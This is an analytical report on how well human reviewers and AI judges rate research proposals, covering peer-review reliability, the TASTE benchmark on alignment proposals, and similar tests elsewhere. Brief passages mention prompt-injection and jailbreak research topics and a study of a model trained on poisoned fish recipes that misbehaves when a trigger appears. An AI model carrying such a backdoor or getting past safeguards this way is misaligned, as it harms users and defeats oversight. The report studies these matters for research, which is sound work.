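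On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. This rise could easily be chance (p = 0.12), so the study is only weak evidence that judgement drifts in a consistent direction. It is better evidence that individual scores are unstable, since the intraclass correlation between the two rounds was only 0.59. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to clearly show a change of mind. As a group, the researchers did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

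Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the improvement disappeared when they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. The corrected estimate was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the evaluator may still have helped a little. Without the repeated idea, they could have mistaken a change in the raters for an improvement in the AI. Anyone testing an AI judge can guard against this with little extra work by showing the human raters some proposals twice.

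### Whether reviewers' scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree often and still be right more often than not. The largest test of whether they are right covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile, where lower is better. Among the funded grants, a percentile about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after controlling for the applicant's publications, career stage, earlier grants and institution. The panels therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

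Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this dataset with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better percentile about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants in the best two percentiles clearly stood out from the rest in citations.

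These findings are compatible because citations are spread so unevenly across grants. The median grant in the full dataset led to 116 citations, but the mean was 291. A 15% difference between group averages can be real and still be of little use for choosing between two particular grants.

The NeurIPS papers show a similar pattern. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later and found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' quality scores and citations among accepted papers. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better (0.25) than the quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

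Citations are only a proxy for value, but if experts can barely predict even which good proposals will be cited most, an AI judge could match the experts' choices perfectly and still be bad at finding the projects that will succeed.

### How reviewers treat novel ideas

Averaging more reviews does not remove errors that reviewers share. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) looked for such errors in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers, some from the field and some from outside it, reviewed 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150 short ones. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

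A little novelty helped a proposal, but those that departed furthest from existing research received lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, and that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the approaches they know.

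The evidence about expertise is stronger than the evidence about novelty, because Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty. They acknowledge that very novel projects may have lower expected value. If so, the reviewers were right to mark them down. A funder that mainly wants a few major successes might still back some of those projects, since a project that will probably fail can be worth funding if success would matter enough.

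A shared dislike of novelty would also make reviewers agree more, so their labels would look more reliable. Measured against those labels, an AI judge with the same dislike would score higher than one that recognised a good but unusual idea.

### What disagreement does to a test of an AI judge

A simple model shows how much disagreement limits such a test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

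a = q² + (1 − q)².

If raters do better than guessing, this gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Two raters who agree on 53% of pairs are each right about 62% of the time, and two who agree on 77% are each right about 87% of the time. Raters can therefore be usefully accurate even when they agree barely more often than chance.

Now suppose that the test takes its gold labels from one of these raters, and an AI judge picks the better proposal with probability p. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

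pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A perfect judge has p = 1 and scores q. Every time the rater makes a mistake, the test marks the perfect judge wrong.

| Agreement between raters | Accuracy of each rater | Score of a perfect judge | True accuracy of a judge that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 62% | 91% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% | 64% |

A judge that scores 60% could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how accurate the labels are. In Baig and colleagues' test, people scored an estimated 77% and the best AI scored 60%. If the labels were as accurate as those people and the other assumptions held, the AI was actually correct about 64% of the time, so poor labels can't explain most of its errors.

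Noisy labels also make good judges hard to tell apart. If raters agree with one another 53% of the time, a perfect judge should match a single rater's labels 62% of the time, and a judge that is right 75% of the time should match them 56% of the time. On a test of 200 pairs, chance alone can move either score by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Taking a majority vote improves the labels, but accuracy rises slowly as raters are added. The majority would be right about 68% of the time with three such raters and about 72% with five. Roughly twenty would be needed to reach the 87% that one rater from the more consistent group achieves.

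An AI judge may also be better than the human raters it is tested against. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers. In blind comparisons, another AI model and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. Writing a useful review is a different task from ranking proposals, but if an AI were also better at ranking, a test with noisy human labels could hide most of its advantage.

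These calculations depend on assumptions that often fail:

- **Some pairs are easier than others.** Suppose 6% of pairs are obvious to everyone and raters guess on the rest. They will agree on 53% of pairs, but each will be right only 53% of the time, not 62%. If raters are equally skilled and never do worse than guessing on any pair, 53% agreement means an accuracy between 53% and 62%, and 77% agreement means one between 77% and 87%.
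- **Some raters are better than others.** Agreement of 77% could come from two raters who are each right 87% of the time, or from one who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 80% of the time. It matters a great deal which of them supplies the labels.
- **Raters make the same mistakes.** Two people who always choose the more familiar idea will agree on every pair, even if familiarity has nothing to do with quality. Shared mistakes make the formula overestimate accuracy.
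- **The two answers are not equally likely.** NeurIPS committees that decided at random would still agree on about 65% of papers. The formula would wrongly credit them with being right 77% of the time, so it should not be used on accept-or-reject decisions where most papers fail.

The model also assumes that every pair has a right answer, but two raters who want different things from research can disagree and both be right by their own standards.

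### Random error or different values

Reviewers may disagree because they misjudge which proposals are better, or because they have different views of what makes a proposal good. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, Stephen Cole, a co-author of the NSF experiment, argues that reviewers disagree because scientists in every field have reached little consensus about research at the frontier, not because of bias or the review system. Harnad goes further and regards some disagreement as a healthy and informative part of science.

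Alignment research leaves reviewers much room to disagree about what matters, so two reviewers could agree about what each project would probably find and still rank the projects differently. One may favour a proposal to detect deception in current models because it could help within a year, while the other may prefer theoretical work on much more capable systems.

The cause of reviewers' disagreement determines how to use their labels. If reviewers are making random errors, averaging many labels will reveal the better proposal, and a judge that differs from any one reviewer may be right. If reviewers have different values, the average depends on who took part. A judge that matched it perfectly would have learned that group's priorities, and a different group of equally good researchers could reasonably reject its choices.

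After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the organisers contacted senior reviewers who had overseen papers on which two committees had disagreed, and showed them what the other committee had written. Of those who replied, 48% said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement, 45% stood by their committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had plainly made a mistake, missing an incorrect proof or similar earlier work that the other had found. The 45% are harder to interpret. People may defend a decision because they value different things or because they have already made it.

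Asking the same people twice can help separate the explanations. If disagreement were all momentary error, people would disagree with themselves about as often as with each other. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.59 when the same person rated twice, well above the 0.18 to 0.29 between different people in the Norwegian study, which suggests that some differences between reviewers last. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different material and because a habitually generous rater counts as consistent in Zhang and colleagues' figure. A better test would have several people rate the same alignment proposals twice.

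Comparing large panels from different schools of thought would provide stronger evidence about why reviewers disagree. For example, one panel could consist of people who work mainly on experiments with current models, and the other of people who work mainly on theory. If reviewers disagree only because of random errors, those errors should average out within each panel, and the two panels should produce similar rankings. If the rankings still differ, that would suggest the groups have different values or different beliefs about how AI will develop. Two large panels drawn from the same mixed population could not distinguish these explanations, because their average rankings would converge in both cases.

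Reviewers could also exchange facts and arguments, then give new verdicts privately. This should reduce disagreement caused by missed flaws but not disagreement about priorities. The verdicts should be private because a group can easily reach a consensus that other groups do not share, as the NIH panels did.

It would help most to ask reviewers separately how likely a project is to succeed, what it would show, and how much that would matter. Reviewers who give similar forecasts but different importance scores disagree about values. The forecasts can eventually be checked against results, so an AI judge could be tested on them, while the funder decides which results matter most.

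## How AI judges did on alignment research proposals

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues published TASTE, the first benchmark to test AI judges on alignment research proposals. Its gold labels come from human reviewers, who often disagree, so the researchers had to find a way to get usable labels before they could score any model.

### Writing the proposals

The proposals originated from 93 project ideas that researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pitch and wrote questions that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) score well in tests but fail against new attacks after release. Baig and colleagues added some questions and dropped those that were vague or revealed a pitch's main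 insight, which left 45.

The selection process kept three of the model's short proposals for each question, favouring those that resembled the human pitches. The model then expanded each one to 400–500 words and cut it to about half that length. It did this ten times per proposal, and an AI judge chose the best version. This produced 135 proposals, each with a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

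For example, an earlier version of the system wrote a proposal about the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and training seems to improve this only up to a point. The proposal is therefore to find out which changes to the format of the reasoning make it more faithful without retraining. Breaking a question into smaller ones is among the few changes known to help.

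The plan sorts other possible changes into four groups: splitting up the problem, checking the work, restricting the format or length, and stating sources and assumptions. The researchers would try them on a couple of models using existing tests, record accuracy as well as faithfulness, and combine the changes that worked. If the project succeeded, developers would get a practical catalogue that might, for instance, recommend splitting up maths problems and adding a checking step to factual questions.

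A judge could reasonably favour or reject this proposal. The project is cheap and developers could use its results at once, but the plan gives little reason to expect any particular change to work. In later instructions to the model, Baig and colleagues warn against inventing categories to organise ideas, which they consider the most damaging habit in AI-written proposals. In December 2025 they entered this proposal and one other, which they had picked as the best of 40, in the meeting that ranked projects for Anthropic's fellows. They didn't tell the people there that AI had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. The other proposal ranked 37th out of 74, and this one ranked last.

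### How ten researchers judged them

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. They had six months to four years of experience. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, working alone. Each had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues told them to think like mentors choosing projects for fellows and to overlook details that would be easy to fix. They also told them to disregard how well a proposal answered its question, since all the proposals did this well enough.

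The four then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements over five questions, and each researcher then revised their own scores. Because both pairs covered every question, Baig and colleagues could compare each pair's verdicts with those of people who had not heard its discussion. This comparison matters because members of the NIH panels agreed with one another after discussion but not with other panels.

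| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement across all judgements was still close to the 50% that guessing would give. It rose only among judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues also tried a quicker alternative to discussion, averaging a strongly confident researcher's first score with their partner's. This gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for the researcher's first score alone. They conclude that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack. The evidence for this is thin. The three figures rest on only 44 to 70 comparisons each, so a difference of 11 points could easily be chance. Discussion may also work by showing people which of their opinions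 are shaky. If researchers then kept "strong" for the clear cases, agreement on those cases would rise even if nobody's judgement had improved.

Recordings of the discussions help to explain why the researchers disagreed. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
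| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, and more time and clearer writing could reduce these. A fifth came from different priorities, which more careful reading would not resolve. The largest group was about questions of fact that experiments might eventually settle.

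In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it only did what the question asked and preferred a more original idea. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Because every proposal was scored on the same scale, a pair could contain answers to different questions. This is true of 74 pairs, and the other 18 contain answers to the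 same question.

The 77% estimate for people comes from scores given by the researchers in the other discussion pair. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. This picked a winner in 85 of the 92 proposal pairs, and the other seven were ties. Mixing a harsh scorer with a lenient one adds noise, so the method probably understates how well one person would do. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random instead.

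The filters made the labels more consistent but concentrated them among fewer researchers. Six of the ten researchers supplied all 92 gold labels, and three of those six supplied 79, including one who supplied 38. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts the taste of three people.

The filters also made the task easier than most funding decisions. The proposals in each pair scored at least two points apart, typically a 4 and a 2 or a 3 and a 1. A funder making its final choices has to compare proposals that are much closer in quality. In that respect, judging these pairs is more like screening, although the earlier selection had already removed the worst proposals.

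### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight companies. The prompt described the study, included the researchers' rubric and asked the model to predict which of two proposals a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. Each model judged each pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and its answer was the proposal with the higher average probability. The models used the highest reasoning setting tested.

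| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions, question shown | Same question, question shown | Same question, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
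| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

These seven include the highest and lowest scores. General ability did not predict success. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, beat Opus 5, which came out nine months later and is far stronger at most tasks. However, Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped noticeably without a few proposals that appear in many pairs.

Most models did worst when both proposals answered the same question. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy on these pairs was 33% with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. The models' written reasons suggest they did worse because they judged how well each proposal answered the question, which the rubric had told both models and people to disregard. By Fable 5's count, this drove 42% of the verdicts on same-question pairs and 5% on the others. A proposal that follows the question closely may also look unoriginal, as one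 did to the researcher who disliked the jailbreak project.

There are only 18 such pairs, and a judge guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 27% to 73%, so Fable 5's 31% means little on its own. The stronger evidence is that 16 of the 19 models scored below half and most improved when the question was removed, though they all judged the same 18 pairs. Even with the question removed, they scored only about chance, while other researchers agreed with 82% of the labels that could be checked. An automated researcher that generates a hundred answers to one question would need a judge that can make this kind of comparison.

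Position bias varied widely between models. Swapping the order of the proposals moved Fable 5's probabilities by 4 percentage points on average, no more than repeating the question in the same order did. Swapping moved the probabilities of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by 25 points, but repeating the question moved them by 16, so much of what looks like position bias in that model is general inconsistency. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to score higher (the correlation between sensitivity and score was −0.46), even though averaging both orders had already removed some of the bias.

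Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Fable 5 scored 46% without the rubric and 60% with it. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past verdicts raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' written reasons show that they often used the examples to form crude rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked.

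Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats. It rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

### How much weight the 60% can bear

A score on 92 pairs is imprecise. If a judge guesses, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5's 60% is therefore compatible with a long-run score anywhere from 50% to 70%. The true margin is wider still, because the pairs share proposals and are not independent.

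Picking the best of many models adds another problem, since the luckiest of 19 guessers will look better than a typical one. On average, the highest of 19 independent results lies 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is

50% + 1.84 × 5.2% = 59.6%.

If none of the nineteen judges had any taste, the best of them would still be expected to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so the best score expected from luck alone is lower. If the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it would be about 57%.

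The other scores are also consistent with guessing. All 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Independent guessing would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A few models could still have modest skill that is hidden in that spread, but the headline scores give no strong reason to think that any particular model does.

Fable 5's improvement with reasoning is better evidence, because a model that was only guessing wouldn't be expected to improve steadily as it reasoned for longer. Its gain of 12 points is 11 more correct pairs. Two independent sets of guesses would differ on about 46 of the 92 pairs, so a gain that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty. But sixteen of the models have adjustable reasoning, so it wouldn't be surprising if at least one showed such a gain by luck. Fable 5 showed the same trend when it scored proposals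 one at a time, which makes luck less likely, but that test used the same proposals and labels. The models generally gained less from reasoning when asked for their own opinion.

The evidence slightly favours the view that Fable 5 has some skill at this task, and a larger test could settle the question. If the best judge's true rate of agreement with the labels is 60%, a test would need roughly 370 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing this after allowing for 19 attempts. The benchmark has about a quarter of that number.

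The gap between the models and people is easier to establish. People scored 77% and Fable 5 scored 60%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors, and most models scored well below 60%. The gap is less certain for Fable 5, because it shrinks without the pairs that include any of four proposals, each of which appears in ten pairs. On the remaining 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%. A difference of 8 points on so few pairs could easily be chance.

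The agreement formula put Fable 5's true accuracy at about 64%, with a margin of error running from 50% to 77%. The formula's correction for label errors is smaller if the gold labels are more accurate than the other researchers' judgments used to check them. For example, if the gold labels were right 95% of the time and the other researchers 80%, the two would still agree on 77% of pairs, but Fable 5's true accuracy would be about 61%.

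The formula can also help check whether a good judge scored poorly because the labels were wrong. On 63 pairs, most of the comparisons with the other researchers supported the gold label. Under the formula's assumptions, about 98% of those labels should be right, so a judge with 90% accuracy would score about 88% on them. Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3 scored 57%, so both models missed many pairs on which people agreed. On the 16 pairs where the other researchers mostly contradicted the label, both scored 56%.

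### Objections from readers

When the study appeared online, one reader argued that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. The researchers' agreement had exceeded chance only after discussion. On this view, the study shows that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, and letting models debate in a similar way might close much of the gap.

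The study's reply accepted both facts and conceded that the narrower wording would be more precise. It defended the test by arguing that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a script that imitates a conversation. The evidence for this is mixed, since only Fable 5 made consistent use of the extra time. The reply also said that some other arrangement of prompts would probably improve the models' scores. A fair comparison would require scoring the researchers' first, solo judgements on the same 92 pairs, or letting several models debate each pair.

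Another reader thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had been given a fair chance. By this reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Misreading and ignorance of earlier work made up a quarter of the causes of disagreement, which supports this view. An earlier round of data collection also supports it. Researchers in that round compared proposals of about 500 words without discussion or confidence ratings and agreed only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that they would have needed more time as well as a discussion. The 60% and the 77% are therefore both scores for quick judgements, and are weaker evidence of how well a judge would do with an hour to read the relevant papers.

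A third objection was that Anthropic could use a test of research taste to train models that are better at research in general, including research that makes AI more powerful. The reply was that automatic scores already exist for much of that research, so companies will train for it anyway, while safety depends more on questions that only people can judge. According to the reply, training on one such test has also probably not transferred well to others so far, though it might in future. Better transfer would make the benchmark both more useful for safety and riskier. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so its method of collecting labels is likely to have more influence than the pairs themselves.

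### Other tests of judgement on safety research

Research judgement includes planning experiments as well as choosing proposals. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (July 2026) tested this planning skill by showing seven models only the main finding from each of four alignment papers and asking them to predict the follow-up experiments. The models had up to 64 attempts per run, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which predictions matched.

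The results differed more between papers than between AI systems. For one paper, the systems together found all eight hidden experiments, but for another they found only two of seven. The second paper trained a model on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes. This model behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The AI systems predicted the obvious follow-ups, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. None predicted any of the five experiments about inoculation prompting, a training method that openly asks for bad behaviour during training so that it does not spread to ordinary use. Even after being shown one of those experiments, the systems found few of the rest.

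Stronger models again had no clear advantage. With 64 attempts, the older Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers. On two of them, Fable 5 ranked fourth of the seven models, behind GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Each figure is an average of only four runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

A critic pointed out that the study had wrongly flagged two models as having memorised a paper, including one released before the paper came out. The critic thought memorisation was unlikely, but worried that the samples were small and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' full ability. The author admitted the mistake and ran a second check, which also found little sign of memorisation.

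A more basic limit is that a model gets no credit for a good experiment that the original researchers did not run. One model suggested reversing the recipes, so that the fish dishes were safe and the others poisonous, to test whether fish had any special role in triggering the bad behaviour. This counted as a miss. Low scores therefore show only that models do not predict what particular researchers will do next, not that they plan badly.

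Models have done better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and other fields where no experiment can settle the question. The researchers reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an objection to it is good. Experts rated each objection on qualities such as correctness, clarity and how central a point it attacked, then gave it an overall rating from 0 to 1.

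One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds plausible, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts scored the objection 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true means that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts scored that objection between 0.95 and 1.

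The paper tested models from 2025 and earlier, and GPT-5 did best. On 209 objections that two experts had rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by an average of 0.139 on a weighted combination of the qualities, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. When ranking objections to the same position, GPT-5 made less than half the error of random ratings. Models that were better in general usually ranked objections better, but this was not true of proposals in TASTE.

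Extra reasoning made little difference in ten comparisons of models with and without it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train reasoning mainly on maths and code, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about Fable 5's improvement on proposals, although Fable 5 is a much newer model.

People also agreed more about arguments than about proposals. In one exercise, four to six experts rated 52 objections separately, then discussed them for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. The large initial disagreements often arose because experts read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail an objection needs to refute a position. In one case, experts who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct still came to agree closely on how strong the objection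 was. But the experts had far more time than the researchers in TASTE and discussed the objections with one another, so their final agreement does not show that an outside group would reach the same ratings.

AI judges could do well on this dataset by recognising an objection's style without following its argument. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak objections, and the long objections that experts wrote themselves are almost always strong.

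The same researchers have since enlarged the dataset to 1,461 objections and made it the main part of a broader measure, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Ratings of arguments make up 60% of the index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score for this part is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, even an excellent judge would score only about 85.

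Another 20% tests consistency, for example whether a model ever assigns a higher probability to two events both happening than to one of them alone. The last 20% is 407 decision theory questions about how to act when someone has predicted your choice or when you are dealing with copies of yourself. Fable 5 answered 98% of these correctly, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI says random guessing would get.

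In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Random guessing scores 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate the practical ceiling at about 91. The best scores have risen steadily since late 2024. But Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, barely above chance.

Part of this contrast may be noise, since Opus 5's score on TASTE has a margin of 10 points and rose to 62% under a different prompt. The tasks also differ. A careful reader can usually find the flaw in a bad argument from the text alone, but the value of a proposal depends on things outside the text, such as what other researchers have tried, whether a technique will work and which problems future systems will have. A model could therefore be good at spotting faulty reasoning in a proposal and still be poor at telling which of two sound proposals matters more.

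Newer models may do better on both. Baig and colleagues tested models only up to Opus 5, from July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5. Anthropic judged the new model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", but that assessment covers AI research and engineering as a whole and doesn't measure how well the model would choose between two proposals.

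## How well AI judges match expert opinion in other fields

TASTE has only 92 pairs, so luck could account for much of the best model's 60% score. Other fields have much larger tests. In some, AI judges did no better than guessing, and in others they agreed with experts more often than experts agreed with one another. The results differ mostly because of what the judges were given to read and who supplied the right answers.

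### The first large test

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one project proposal each on seven topics in prompting language models, including safety. An AI system wrote proposals on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers, including some who had written proposals, then scored them without knowing who wrote each one. Si and colleagues tested whether AI judges could tell the top quarter of proposals by average score from the bottom quarter.

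The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet making pairwise comparisons, was right 53.3% of the time. The others scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. The experts did little better. When half of the reviewers' scores were used to pick the top and bottom quarters of the proposals, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. The AI scores all match whole numbers out of 60, so the test probably used about 60 proposals. With that many, the margin of error is roughly 13 points, which is too wide to tell whether the best judge did better than guessing or worse than the experts.

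The same judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done much better in an earlier trial. Si and colleagues rewrote about 1,200 conference papers as proposals and paired accepted papers with rejected ones. The judge picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. People also agree more about finished papers than about proposals. The agreement measure that gave 56.1% for proposals gave 66% and 72% for papers at two conferences. Authors can drop failed experiments from a finished paper, so a proposal rewritten from one may still contain hints about the results. A judge can therefore score higher on these proposals than it would on untested ideas.

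### Higher scores when quality varies more

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists. In each vote, an expert compared two AI-written proposals based on the same list of paper titles and abstracts. Fourteen AI judges then assessed the same pairs. On overall quality, GPT-4o agreed with the experts least often (59.5% of the time) and Gemini 3 Pro most often (72.6%), while eleven of the fourteen judges agreed with them between 62% and 66% of the time. Guessing would have matched the experts about 51% of the time.

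These proposals were easier to tell apart than most. They came from 24 AI systems of very different strength, and judging by the systems' ratings, the best would beat the worst in 97% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that weak systems often wrote short, generic proposals or left out the analysis of the problem. Always picking the proposal from the higher-rated system would score about 73% if every pair of systems were compared equally often. The best AI judge did no better, although it did not know which system wrote each proposal. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it could choose between two ideas of similar quality.

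The judges did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Models that wrote good proposals did not always judge them well. GPT-5.1 ranked first at writing proposals but ninth at judging them, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked tenth at writing and first at judging.

Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 56.8% of the time, and every AI judge scored higher. A second measure of expert agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, which would normally mean about 80% agreement for a choice between two equally common answers. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most disagreements were between a win and a tie, with few experts picking opposite winners. The AI judges received half credit whenever the expert had declared a tie, so 56.8% is probably too low a benchmark for them.

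### Approving too many plans

Ho and colleagues tested whether AI judges can screen out unsound research plans, using their 1,099 plans from machine-learning papers. Conference reviewers had rated 641 of the plans as sound and 458 as unsound. A plan counted as sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis, whether or not the idea was important. With an ordinary prompt, twelve models approved 92% of the sound plans on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones.

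With a harsher prompt to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. The average of the share of sound plans approved and the share of unsound plans rejected was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the harsh one, where guessing gives 50%. The harsh prompt therefore made the models stricter but, overall, no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best average with the ordinary prompt (70%) but rejected every plan with the harsh one, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69% with the harsh prompt. A funder would therefore have to tune the prompt separately for each model.

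The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including results, which could make the comparison unfair, so Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these experts considered unsound.

The published percentages also imply that the experts gave the same verdict as the conference reviewers on about 260 of the 327 plans. The experts rejected 92% of the plans that the reviewers had rated unsound and approved 58% of those rated sound, for an average of 75%. The best model averaged 69% on the same plans. Experts who had not seen the results were too strict and the models were too lenient, but the best model was not much worse than the experts at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

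Models can catch serious mistakes. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This supports using AI to remove hopeless proposals, though real proposals usually have subtler flaws. Even a judge that searched the literature approved 66% of the unsound plans at a stricter setting and almost all of them at looser ones.

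AI judges are lenient in other fields too. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned 120 management articles into short pitches that gave only the research question and theory. They asked eleven models which of four journal tiers had published each article. The models were right 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Six models never used the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

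Three of these models also compared pitches in pairs, and picked the one from the better journal 74–79% of the time. A judge that is too lenient to match the journals' standards can therefore still produce a useful ranking.

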